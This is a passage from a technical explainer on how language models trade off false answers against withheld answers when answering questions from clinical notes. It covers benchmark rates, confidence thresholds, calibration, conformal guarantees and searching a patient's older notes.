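| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.681 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
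| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Eleven of the 13 models had F1 scores between 0.669 and 0.738, but false-answer rates across all 13 ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same F1 score, yet DeepSeek gave twice as many false answers.

The formula shows how such differences cancel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.028 in F1 over LLaMA 4 Maverick by declining more of the unanswerable questions, but lost 0.021 on the answerable ones, mainly because it declined more of those too. This left a gap of only 0.007, even though Maverick's false-answer rate was nearly double Claude's.

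The study had only 154 unanswerable questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Three models (Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and LLaMA 4 Scout) had significantly higher false-answer rates than Sonnet 4.5. The differences between Sonnet 4.5 and the other nine models were not statistically significant.

Across all the models, only 1.9% of the questions were answerable but received an answer that shared almost no words with the reference answer. False answers were more than twice as common, at 4.4%, even though only a quarter of the questions were unanswerable. Over-abstentions made up another 8.7%. Much of the remaining F1 loss came from spans that started or ended in the wrong place, which may matter little to a clinician who can see the surrounding text.

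Models with higher F1 tended to give fewer false answers, with a correlation of −0.59. But much of that correlation arises because F1 includes credit for declining unanswerable questions. When Sinha and McDonald used F1 on the answerable questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with 13 models.

### What one unanswerable example changed

A prompt change can affect F1 by changing which spans the model extracts or whether it answers. Sinha and McDonald separate the two effects using each question's change in score. If the question is answerable and the model answered it both before and after the prompt change, they attribute the score change to extraction. They attribute all other score changes to a shift in the decision to answer.

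Here is an invented prompt change, tested on four questions about the March summary:

| Question | Before | After | Change in score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which antibiotic did he go home on? | "cefazolin for six weeks" (0.4) | "cefazolin" (1) | +0.6 | Extraction |
| What grew in his blood cultures? | "Staphylococcus aureus" (1) | "Staphylococcus aureus" (1) | 0 | Extraction |
| Has he injected drugs? | "No history of injection drug use" (1) | Declines (0) | −1 | Decision to answer |
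| Why does he take warfarin? | "Warfarin held for drainage" (0) | Declines (1) | +1 | Decision to answer |

F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the whole gain comes from the antibiotic question. With the new prompt, the system also avoids a false answer and withholds a correct one, but these two changes cancel out in F1.

Sinha and McDonald tested four prompts on all 13 models. The averages were:

| Worked examples in the prompt | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
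|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| One answerable question | 0.698 | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Two answerable questions | 0.706 | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Two answerable questions and one unanswerable | 0.693 | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Adding the unanswerable example lowered F1 by 0.0126. Changes in whether the models answered contributed −0.0127, and changes in extraction contributed +0.0001. Twelve of the 13 models declined more of the answerable questions. The prompt with no examples and the prompt with all three have almost the same F1, but they differ in their balance of false answers and withheld answers.

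The extra caution led the models to withdraw 272 answers, three-quarters of which had been good, with an F1 of at least 0.5. The withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.70, not detectably worse than the 0.745 for the answers the models kept. The models also began to answer about 50 answerable questions that they had previously declined, so the net increase in over-abstentions was about 220.

On the unanswerable questions, the example removed 73 false answers and introduced 18, a net reduction of 55. The models therefore lost roughly three good answers for every false answer removed.

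Most of the benefit came from one model, LLaMA 4 Scout, which accounted for 34 of the 55. The false-answer rate fell in only seven of the 13 models. Scout's rate was 26% with no examples, rose to 40% with one answerable example, and dropped to 12% once the prompt included the unanswerable one. A team that edits a prompt to improve the wording of answers could change the false-answer rate this much without noticing, unless it remeasures the rate after every edit.

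The effect of the answerable examples is less clear. Measured by token F1, 64% of their small gain came from the decision to answer. Measured by RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings and relationships in two answers instead of their words, 73% of the gain came from extraction. No radiologist reviewed the answers to determine which measure was more accurate.

### Whether better reading or a second opinion helps

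Sinha and McDonald found no link between how well a model extracted answers from a report and how likely it was to give a false answer when that report didn't contain the real one. They compared the two in 52 reports that had both answerable and unanswerable questions. A one-standard-deviation improvement in extraction multiplied the odds of a false answer by 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.18. Each report had only about four answerable questions, so the measure of extraction is noisy and the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Still, a developer probably shouldn't count on better extraction to reduce false answers.

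Agreement between models was more useful. In another experiment, Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question, even if they chose different spans. This rule can only turn answers into abstentions, so it can't raise a model's false-answer rate. The researchers used half of the reports to choose the required number of models and the other half to measure the effect, repeating this for 200 random splits.

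Without worked examples in the prompt, the rule lowered the average false-answer rate by 4 points and raised over-abstention by 1 point, with no detectable change in F1. That is about 6 fewer false answers and 5 more withheld answers per model. The unanswerable example in the prompt had led to about 4 fewer false answers and 17 more withheld answers. Agreement therefore gave a much better tradeoff, presumably because the other models' decisions add information about each question, while the example mostly made models more cautious in general.

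The full rule's main drawback is that it takes 13 model calls to answer one question. A smaller version that used just one other model typically lowered the false-answer rate by 4.9 points but also lowered F1 by 0.013. The full rule helped most where false answers were most common to begin with. It cut DeepSeek V3.2's false-answer rate by 14 points, but the average gain was only 1 point when the prompt already contained the unanswerable example.

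### How far these rates can be trusted

All the RadQA results come from one hospital's radiology reports. No clinician reviewed the models' answers to judge whether a false answer would have misled anyone. The labels are also imperfect.

Sekharan and colleagues' results on SQuAD 2.0 suggest that wrong labels can considerably inflate the measured false-answer rate. When the frontier models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions labelled unanswerable, a separate language model judged the answers from the passage and question without seeing the label, and accepted more than 90% of them. The judge may have been too lenient, but the wrong labels that Rajpurkar and colleagues found could account for some of these answers. When a system's false-answer rate is close to the share of wrong labels, a hospital should have clinicians read every apparent false answer before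 trusting the rate.

Performance on single reports is also a poor guide to performance on long histories. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on patient timelines averaging about 30 admissions in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* Of the 1,000 questions, 286 contained an assumption or request that the history did not support. On average, the models handled 15% of these correctly when given as much of the history as they could take in, and at best 34% when a search selected the relevant facts.

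Akinrele and colleagues' results show the same pattern as those from RadQA. With one of the search methods, three of the models were right on 65% to 67% of the answerable questions, but on 20%, 31% and 48% of the unanswerable ones. The timelines were synthetic conversations based on hospital records, and larger models would probably do better.

*AusClinBench* (2026) includes newer, stronger models than those Sinha and McDonald tested, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and reports accuracy, confident errors and declined questions separately. It tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy without giving the models a text to read, so its rates do not apply to patient records, but it suggests that newer models still differ in how readily they answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions, compared with 1.5% for Opus 5.5, and made fewer confident errors than ten more accurate models. The benchmark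 ran Haiku through a route with an unrecorded prompt, which may partly explain why it declined so often.

Counting errors is harder when a system writes prose, because some replies neither clearly answer nor clearly decline. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. On unanswerable questions, one system mostly said the information was missing, then offered related information anyway. Another refused every unanswerable question, but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. An automated judge agreed with the human verdict on whether a reply was a refusal in only 45 of 80 cases. A hospital testing such a system could count hedged replies as a third category and have people classify at least a sample of the replies.

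### Why the share of unanswerable questions matters

A clinician doesn't see a false-answer rate. She sees an answer on the screen and has to decide whether to believe it. How often such an answer is unsupported depends on the two error rates and on how many of the questions at her hospital are unanswerable:

Unsupported share of displayed answers = *u* × false-answer rate / [*u* × false-answer rate + (1 − *u*) × (1 − over-abstention rate)]

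Suppose clinicians ask 1,000 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick keep the error rates they had on RadQA.

| | Sonnet 4.5, 25% unanswerable | Maverick, 25% unanswerable | Sonnet 4.5, 60% unanswerable | Maverick, 60% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 29 | 57 | 70 | 136 |
| Answers to answerable questions | 654 | 704 | 349 | 376 |
| Unsupported share of displayed answers | 4% | 7% | 17% | 27% |
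| Answers withheld by mistake | 96 | 46 | 51 | 24 |
| Correct abstentions | 221 | 193 | 530 | 464 |

The unsupported share of displayed answers roughly quadruples between the two scenarios, even though neither model changes. With Maverick, it rises from about one answer in 13 to more than one in four. These figures leave out wrong spans given to answerable questions. Selective risk, the share of all displayed answers that are wrong, would include them.

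A 60% share of unanswerable questions is plausible for a system that searches a single document. In the stroke registry study, 64% of form items had no supporting text in the discharge summary, and in the dataset about reasons for drugs, 48% of entries had no answer.

Abstentions become more reliable as the share of unanswerable questions grows. When 25% of the questions are unanswerable, 30% of Sonnet 4.5's abstentions are mistakes, so a clinician who gets no answer has good reason to search the chart herself. When 60% are unanswerable, only 9% of its abstentions are mistakes.

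The share can also change which model is better. At 25%, Maverick gives about 28 more false answers than Sonnet 4.5 but withholds about 50 fewer answers. A hospital should then prefer Sonnet 4.5 only if it considers a false answer at least 1.8 times as bad as a withheld one. At 60%, Maverick gives 66 more false answers and withholds only 27 fewer, so Sonnet 4.5 is preferable even if a withheld answer is twice as bad as a false one.

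F1 rankings, too, depend on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. By the formula, Maverick would have the higher F1 if that share were below about a fifth. At 60%, Sonnet 4.5 would lead by 0.79 to 0.74.

A hospital therefore has to estimate its own share of unanswerable questions by labelling a sample of those its clinicians ask, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 60 of 100 sampled questions were unanswerable, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 69%, and the unsupported share of Maverick's displayed answers could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. After launch, a large change in the abstention rate would suggest that the mix of questions had changed, since Sonnet 4.5 would decline 32% of all questions if 25% were unanswerable and 58% if 60% were.

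The error rates may change with the mix of questions, although this example assumes they stay fixed. If the added unanswerable questions are about subjects the notes never mention, models will probably decline most of them, and the false-answer rate will fall. If they come from charts full of similar drugs and old dates, the rate could rise.

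## Setting a confidence threshold

A hospital can reduce false answers without changing the model by raising the confidence threshold, but the system will then also withhold some good answers. The hospital can measure the result using coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs *W*, an abstention costs *A* and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, and withholding it costs *A*. Showing it is cheaper only when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *A*, which means

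*p* > 1 − *A*/*W*

With *W* = 10 and *A* = 1, the cut-off is 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 2 if shown and a penalty of 1 if withheld, so the system should withhold it. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of *W* to *A*. It falls to 0.5 if a wrong answer is twice as bad as an abstention, and rises to 0.99 if a wrong answer is 100 times as bad.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to systems that query patient databases, and credits it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Its strictest scoring deducts nine points for a wrong answer, the same penalty Kalai and colleagues' grading rule uses for a 90% confidence target, so the cut-off is again 0.9.

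The rule applies the penalty *A* to every abstention, although abstaining on an unanswerable question is the right response and may do little harm. Removing the penalty for those abstentions raises the cut-off slightly, from 0.9 to 0.905 if there is a 5% chance that the question is unanswerable.

Estimating *A* and *W* is harder than doing the algebra. A hospital could measure *A* in minutes of chart searching. *W* depends on the question, since a wrong warfarin dose is more dangerous than a wrong discharge date. It may therefore make sense to use different thresholds for different kinds of question.

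### When the stated confidence is too high

The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right, but the system gives only a score. Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Many models are overconfident, which makes a cut-off that looks strict much too lenient.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on multiple-choice medical exam questions. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a confidence above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. With *W* = 10 and *A* = 1, a cut-off of 0.9 would let all of those answers through at an average penalty of 3.4, compared with 1 for withholding them.

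A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a single number, *T*, before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses *T* to fit a set of labelled questions. For Qwen on the English questions, *T* averaged 8.7. Dividing the five end scores in the warfarin example by 8.7 would lower the probability of "drainage" from 93% to 29%, though it would still rank first. On questions that Mariya had not used to choose *T*, the average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy fell from 39 to 7 percentage points.

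The remaining error can still matter at the top of the scale. In one test half of 1,408 English questions, Qwen's 169 most confident answers had an average scaled confidence of 0.83, but 92% of them were right. No answer reached 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have withheld every answer, including those good enough to show. It is therefore safer to sort local answers into bands by score, measure the accuracy in each band, and use those results to set the cut-off. Even then, the estimate is uncertain, since with 169 answers the true accuracy of that top band could be from 87% to 95%.

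A confidence score can also be well calibrated and still be useless for setting a threshold. A model that is right 31% of the time and assigns 31% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Mariya's other model, Jais, came close to this on the Arabic questions. After scaling, 98% of its answers fell into two bands with average confidences of 0.27 and 0.33.

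A confidence signal must also rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Jais had an AUROC of 0.58 in Arabic, and Qwen had 0.73 in English.

### Reading the trade-off from a curve

Plotting selective risk against coverage shows what share of questions the system would answer at each cut-off and how often those answers would be wrong. The table gives Mariya's results for Qwen, with the average penalty per question when *W* = 10 and *A* = 1.

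| Share of questions answered, most confident first | English: answers wrong | English: cost | Arabic: answers wrong | Arabic: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 4.4 | 57.0% | 5.7 |
| 80% | 38.6% | 3.3 | 53.7% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 30.8% | 2.2 | 49.3% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 21.7% | 1.5 | 44.3% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 9.8% | 1.0 | 35.4% | 1.5 |
| None | – | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

Answering only the most confident fifth of questions incurs about the same penalty as never answering on the English test, and a 50% higher penalty on the Arabic test. Mariya does not attribute the gap to language, because the tests are not translations of each other and differ in subject, level and number of options. A hospital that copied the rule "answer the most confident fifth" from the English test to the Arabic one would get more than three times the error rate.

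Selective risk is the average error rate over all the answers the system shows, so it can hide a high error rate among the least confident ones. Going from 20% to 40% coverage in English raises the overall error rate from 9.8% to 21.7%, but the added answers are wrong 34% of the time. The cost rule applies to each answer separately, so the answers just above the cut-off are the ones to check.

### Choosing a confidence signal

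| Signal | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best span's score minus no-answer score | An extractive model trained on unanswerable questions | Unreliable for kinds of missing answer that the training examples did not cover |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not give | They reflect how predictable the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether the text supports it |
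| Stated confidence | One more line in the prompt | Often too high |
| Agreement over repeated samples | Several model calls per question | Misses an error that the model makes every time |
| Separately trained estimator | Many labelled answers | May need retraining when the answering model changes |

For an extractive system, the score difference is a better starting point than confidence in the span alone. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tried to detect SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions using the highest span probability from a BERT model trained only on answerable ones. Even with the best threshold, the model scored 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always abstaining.

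*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found much the same in five small language models answering general questions without a source text. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. They separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less well, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, and did little better than chance on Reddit users' questions that rested on a false assumption.

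Wagner proposes two cut-offs, one for whether the answer is right and one for whether the question can be answered at all. The second uses a score computed from the model's internal activations. Wagner required one 8-billion-parameter model to answer no more than 15% of unanswerable questions, and set a loose limit of 50% on wrong answers. Within those limits, two cut-offs kept 75% of the model's correct answers, compared with 31% for a single cut-off. The benchmark was rather easy, though, since a classifier given only the words of the question reached an AUROC of 0.87. On the Reddit questions, the internal score's AUROC fell to about 0.7. Hospitals that rent a commercial model also usually can't read its activations, which the second cut-off requires.

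Models have a similar blind spot with medical questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that removing key details from a question changed models' measured uncertainty much less than giving them an option to abstain did.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect and probably the least trustworthy. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model judged which drugs older patients might stop taking. Its confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, so letting it abstain helped only slightly. Measuring confidence by how consistent its answers were did not solve the problem.

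A better way to use a model's self-assessment is to take into account the probability it assigns to each possible rating. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (Song, Jeong and Sung, 2025) has a model rate an answer from 0 to 4, then averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 60% to a rating of 4, 30% to 3 and 10% to 2, the average is 3.5 and the confidence is 3.5/4, or 0.875. This allowed finer control than using the rating the model wrote.

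Agreement over repeated samples works when errors are random, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer, such as "Warfarin held for drainage", ten times out of ten. Agreement between different models, which Sinha and McDonald tested, may be more informative because different models are less likely to share a mistake.

A trained estimator can be simple. Kamath and colleagues used one with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest span probabilities. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared nine signals on questions about medical images and found that none was best across models and datasets. The signal with the best AUROC was not always the one that allowed the system to answer the most questions at an acceptable error rate. A hospital should therefore compare two or three signals on its own questions.

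### What thresholds have achieved on patient records

TrustEHRAgent, a 2025 system by Song, Jeong and Sung, queries a record database and declines to answer when its confidence is too low. They tested it on 580 questions from each of two intensive-care databases. The table shows how many of all the questions it answered correctly as they raised the required reliability.

| Minimum share of displayed answers that must be right | MIMIC-III | eICU |
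|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 62% | 60% |
| 70% | 44% | 25% |
| 90% | 3% | 2% |

At the 90% level, the system correctly answered about 19 of the 580 MIMIC-III questions. Even that is optimistic, because the measure uses whichever threshold works best on the questions being scored, while a hospital has to fix its threshold in advance.

Song, Ward and colleagues did fix their threshold in advance. Their monitor, Sentinel, is a pair of small classifiers that read the steps another model takes while querying a database and estimate how likely the result is to be right. The raw estimates were too high. Of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the calibration questions, 44% scored 0.9 or more, but only 71% of those were right. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw score to observed accuracy, and then applied the cost rule to 2,101 new questions.

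| Cost of a wrong answer, relative to an abstention | Cut-off | Questions answered | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 84% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 38% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 17% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3% | 95% |

The larger GPT-4o did better at the lowest cut-off, where coverage fell from 84% to 55% and accuracy rose from 54% to 69%. At a cut-off of 0.9, it answered almost nothing, because its corrected confidence exceeded that on only three questions.

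Both studies used models that are now old. A stronger model would probably meet a high confidence threshold more often, but its remaining errors may be harder to catch. Sentinel separated right from wrong answers best for the two weakest models, with an AUROC of 0.92, because their failures filled the transcript with error messages and hasty guesses. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.76. Only 3% of the test questions were unanswerable, so the results mostly show how well a threshold catches wrong answers to answerable questions.

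### Thresholds that fail when the questions change

Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy on different questions. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another dataset, such as one based on news articles or trivia. When the model's top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. With a single threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions.

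With a threshold on its raw probability, the model could answer 48% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy. The seven-input estimator, trained on SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in the test, raised that to 56%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 75%. Averaging 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, did about as well as the estimator (57%) but took 30 times the computation.

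The problem persists in newer models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches using Qwen3-14B. Training the model to abstain produced inconsistent gains. The second approach left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which answers to show. On trivia questions, using the selector instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

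They then applied the selector, without recalibrating it, to a second set of questions that people had typed into Google. At a cut-off of 0.85, 11.3% of its answers had been wrong on the trivia questions, but 33.8% were wrong on the Google questions. Averaged over the two cut-offs they tested, the selector scored slightly worse on the Google questions than never answering. Strict grading explains part of this, because it marked some valid answers wrong for their wording.

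A change in the share of unanswerable questions can make a threshold unsuitable, even if the notes and the model stay the same. Suppose 25% of questions are unanswerable, and answers at the cut-off are right 90% of the time, with all the errors being false answers. If the unanswerable share rises to 60%, the odds that a question is unanswerable increase 4.5 times, from 1:3 to 3:2. The odds that an answer with the same score is right then fall from 9:1 to 9:4.5, or a 67% chance. With *W* = 10 and *A* = 1, the expected loss from showing that answer is now 3.3, which is greater than *A*, so the system should withhold it.

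### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a cut-off with a guarantee about future questions. The basic version returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. With 99 labelled questions, for example, it scores each question as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new question, it scores each candidate answer the same way and returns those at or below the cut-off. If the new question is like the other 99, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

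The guarantee held in all of Mariya's tests, to within a fraction of a percentage point. But sets that meet it can be too large to be useful. To reach 90% on the English questions, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options on average, and a quarter of the sets contained every option. For questions about a patient's notes, "no answer" would also have to be one of the candidates, because otherwise the guarantee would be meaningless when the notes lack the answer.

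A second version suits a system that shows a single answer, because it limits the selective risk. If 8 of 100 displayed answers in a labelled sample are wrong, the observed risk is 8%, but the true risk could be as high as 14% (a one-sided 95% bound). *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates this upper bound for each possible cut-off, then picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the hospital's limit. Even with no errors, it takes 29 displayed answers to support a limit of 10% and 59 to support 5%. Trying many cut-offs increases the number of answers needed.

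Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested cut-offs without the safety margin, choosing the most permissive one whose observed error stayed within the limit. With a limit of 20%, error on new questions exceeded the limit in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 when cut-offs were chosen with an upper bound. The second total is smaller because the bound often ruled out every cut-off. With about 1,000 labelled questions on radiology images, the method accepted roughly half the answers from each of the three most accurate models. At a limit of 5%, it accepted no answers from any model.

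Shrestha and Kim (2026) appear to have made this mistake in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*. They had two models extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports and aimed for at least 90% of the accepted findings to be right. Their formula uses the observed error rate without a margin, and on the test data, 87% of one model's accepted findings and 88% of the other's were right.

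Models of similar accuracy also had to reject very different shares of their findings to meet the same limit. Llama 4 Maverick had to reject 20% and GPT-4.1 59%, because GPT-4.1's confidence was a worse guide to its errors. Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, but GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on drug labels. A threshold tuned on one type of document may therefore be too lenient or too strict on another.

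All these guarantees depend on future questions resembling the labelled ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A new note template, a different ward or an updated model can break this condition. The guarantees also hold only on average, so they can fail for a particular group. In Mariya's Arabic test, sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so for only 78% of surgery questions.

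You, Ou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, using models that predict deaths in intensive care. They compared patients who had a particular measurement on record with patients who did not. With a single cut-off for everyone, the worse of the two groups missed the 90% target by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points at new hospitals, and by 6 to 8 points in new care units of one hospital. Separate cut-offs for the two groups narrowed the gap. When the researchers looked at hospitals one at a time, however, the improvement was smaller for two of the three models, and the third did worse with separate cut-offs than with a single one.

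### Steps for setting and keeping a cut-off

1. **Label local answers.** Run the system without a threshold on questions from the hospital's own test set, and have clinicians mark each answer right or wrong. Count every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. Divide the patients into three separate groups.
2. **Choose a signal.** Use the first group to compare two or three signals, and train an estimator if there are enough labels.
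3. **Calibrate it.** Use the second group to measure how often answers in each band of scores are right.
4. **Plot selective risk against coverage.** If no useful level of coverage has a tolerable risk, the hospital needs a better model or signal, because moving the cut-off will not help.
5. **Fix the cut-off from the costs.** Agree on *A* and *W* before looking at the curve, since it is tempting to adjust them until the system answers more. If the hospital wants a guarantee, use an upper bound on the risk and treat questions about the same patient as related. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that ignoring such links between answers could inflate the share that seemed safe to accept from 6% to 27%.
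6. **Test it once.** Apply the cut-off unchanged to the third group and report the coverage as well as the risk. As *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) points out, one method can otherwise look more accurate than another only because it answered fewer questions.
7. **Re-check after any change.** This includes a new model version, prompt, search method, note template or department. Label a fresh sample that includes withheld answers, because displayed answers alone cannot reveal over-abstention.

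Automatic monitoring can't replace the fresh labels. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two standard statistical detectors on business data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The detectors flagged a change in every task, but didn't distinguish the tasks where the guarantee had failed badly from those where it still held.

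## Searching earlier notes when the first has no answer

When no span in the current note passes the confidence threshold, a system can search the patient's older notes before declining to answer. In the invented record, this would show why the man takes warfarin, because the 2021 summary gives the reason and the March summary doesn't. More than half of the answers that Lehman and colleagues' system recovered came from documents other than the summary that prompted the question. But each extra note also gives the system another chance to return text that doesn't answer the question.

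### Four ways to search a record

| Design | Order of search | When it stops | If nothing answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step backwards | Current note, then older ones | A span passes the threshold, or the notes run out | The system can decline, unless its rules force an answer |
| Retrieve passages | Best match first, whatever the date | It has a fixed number of passages | The model still receives that number of passages |
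| Read recent notes | Newest to oldest | The notes reach the model's input limit | The model can report only on the notes it received |
| Let an agent search | The model chooses | The model decides, or reaches a limit on turns | It depends on the instructions |

The simplest design is to step backwards through the notes, which suits a question with one answer in one place. Lehman and colleagues used a two-step version that searched the summary first and then all the prior notes, but after the second step it had to return a sentence even if none answered the question.

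Cahoon and colleagues tested versions of the other three designs on BRIE, their benchmark of questions about Stanford patients' notes. For passage retrieval, they cut each note into pieces of up to 4,000 characters and gave the model the 50 that best matched the question. One version matched keywords, and the other matched meaning, which could link "blood thinner" to a passage about warfarin. Both rank passages against each other, so the model still gets 50 passages from a long record that never mentions warfarin.

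To test reading recent notes, they gave each model whole notes, newest first, up to a limit that ranged from 150,000 to 950,000 tokens depending on the model, and left out any older notes that didn't fit.

Their agent started with a count of the patient's notes and the dates they covered. It wrote a search plan, then searched for notes by keyword, type and date, opened or summarized some of them, and updated a draft answer. It could stop after any turn, up to a limit of 300. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 4 turns on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 6.

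A limit on turns can itself force an agent to answer. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about obstetric and gynecological records, an agent that reaches 20 turns is told to submit its final answer immediately. This is reasonable when the agent only has to pick one of four options, but in a hospital the same rule would force it to answer the questions on which its search had failed.

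### What each search finds

BRIE has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. A language model wrote them from facts it had extracted from the patients' earlier notes, and physicians checked them. The patients had a median of 400 notes each. The earliest fact needed for an answer was typically about 38,000 tokens back, but more than 180,000 back for 63 questions.

The main measure is fact recall, the share of the facts in the reference answer that the model's answer includes. The best result is 0.78 in the paper's main text and 0.80 in the fuller supplementary results. The table uses the supplementary results for the two models that Cahoon and colleagues tested with every design.

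| What the model received | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent notes, up to the model's limit | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 50 passages matched by keyword | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 50 passages matched by meaning | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Results of an agent's own search | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Across all nine models, retrieval by meaning roughly matched or beat reading recent notes, while using 69% fewer tokens on average. For Opus 4.7, filling the input limit costs about $5.00 per question, while retrieving 50 passages costs $0.25. Recall also fell less with retrieval when the evidence was old. When an answer needed a fact from more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by 0.16 for models reading up to their own input limits and by 0.25 for those limited to 180,000 tokens. The other methods showed no significant drop.

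Both models had lower recall with the agent than when reading recent notes. This may be due more to the agent's tools than to a weakness of agents in general, because it could search only by keyword, and its recall was close to that of plain keyword retrieval.

Every method did worse on questions that required facts from several visits. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a patient's attacks of pancreatitis in December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the level of a pancreatic enzyme was normal. Those later admissions suggest that the pain may have another cause. A search that steps backwards through the notes and stops at the first high-confidence span would be especially prone to this error.

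Omission was the main failure in BRIE. Cahoon and colleagues checked facts in the models' answers to a sample of 50 questions and found 99.2% faithful to the record. But they counted a fact as faithful if any note supported it, even if it didn't answer the question. A model asked why the man takes warfarin could reply "Warfarin held for drainage" and pass this check.

BRIE also has no unanswerable questions, so it can't show how often a search ends in a forced answer.

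### How false answers build up

Suppose a system searches *n* notes that don't contain the answer, and each one yields a false answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and 20 notes, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Notes without the answer | If each yields a false answer 5% of the time | If each does so 1% of the time |
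|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The system can also get answerable questions wrong by stopping too early. If the answer is in the twentieth note back and the system stops at the first span that passes, it could stop at any of the 19 notes it searches first. With a 5% chance of stopping at each of them, it would fail to reach the right note 62% of the time.

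Like the overlapping windows of one long note, real notes are not independent, partly because they share text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. If a misleading line appears in ten notes, a model will probably accept it in all of them or in none.

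Second, the notes contain more near misses for some questions than for others. Suppose one question in ten concerns a drug that the notes mention constantly, and each note yields a false answer to it half the time, while the other nine questions never get a false answer. The average is still 5% per note, but after 20 notes only about 10% of the questions have a false answer, well below the formula's 64%. The formula therefore probably overstates the problem, though the risk still grows with each note that adds new text.

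### One threshold for the whole search

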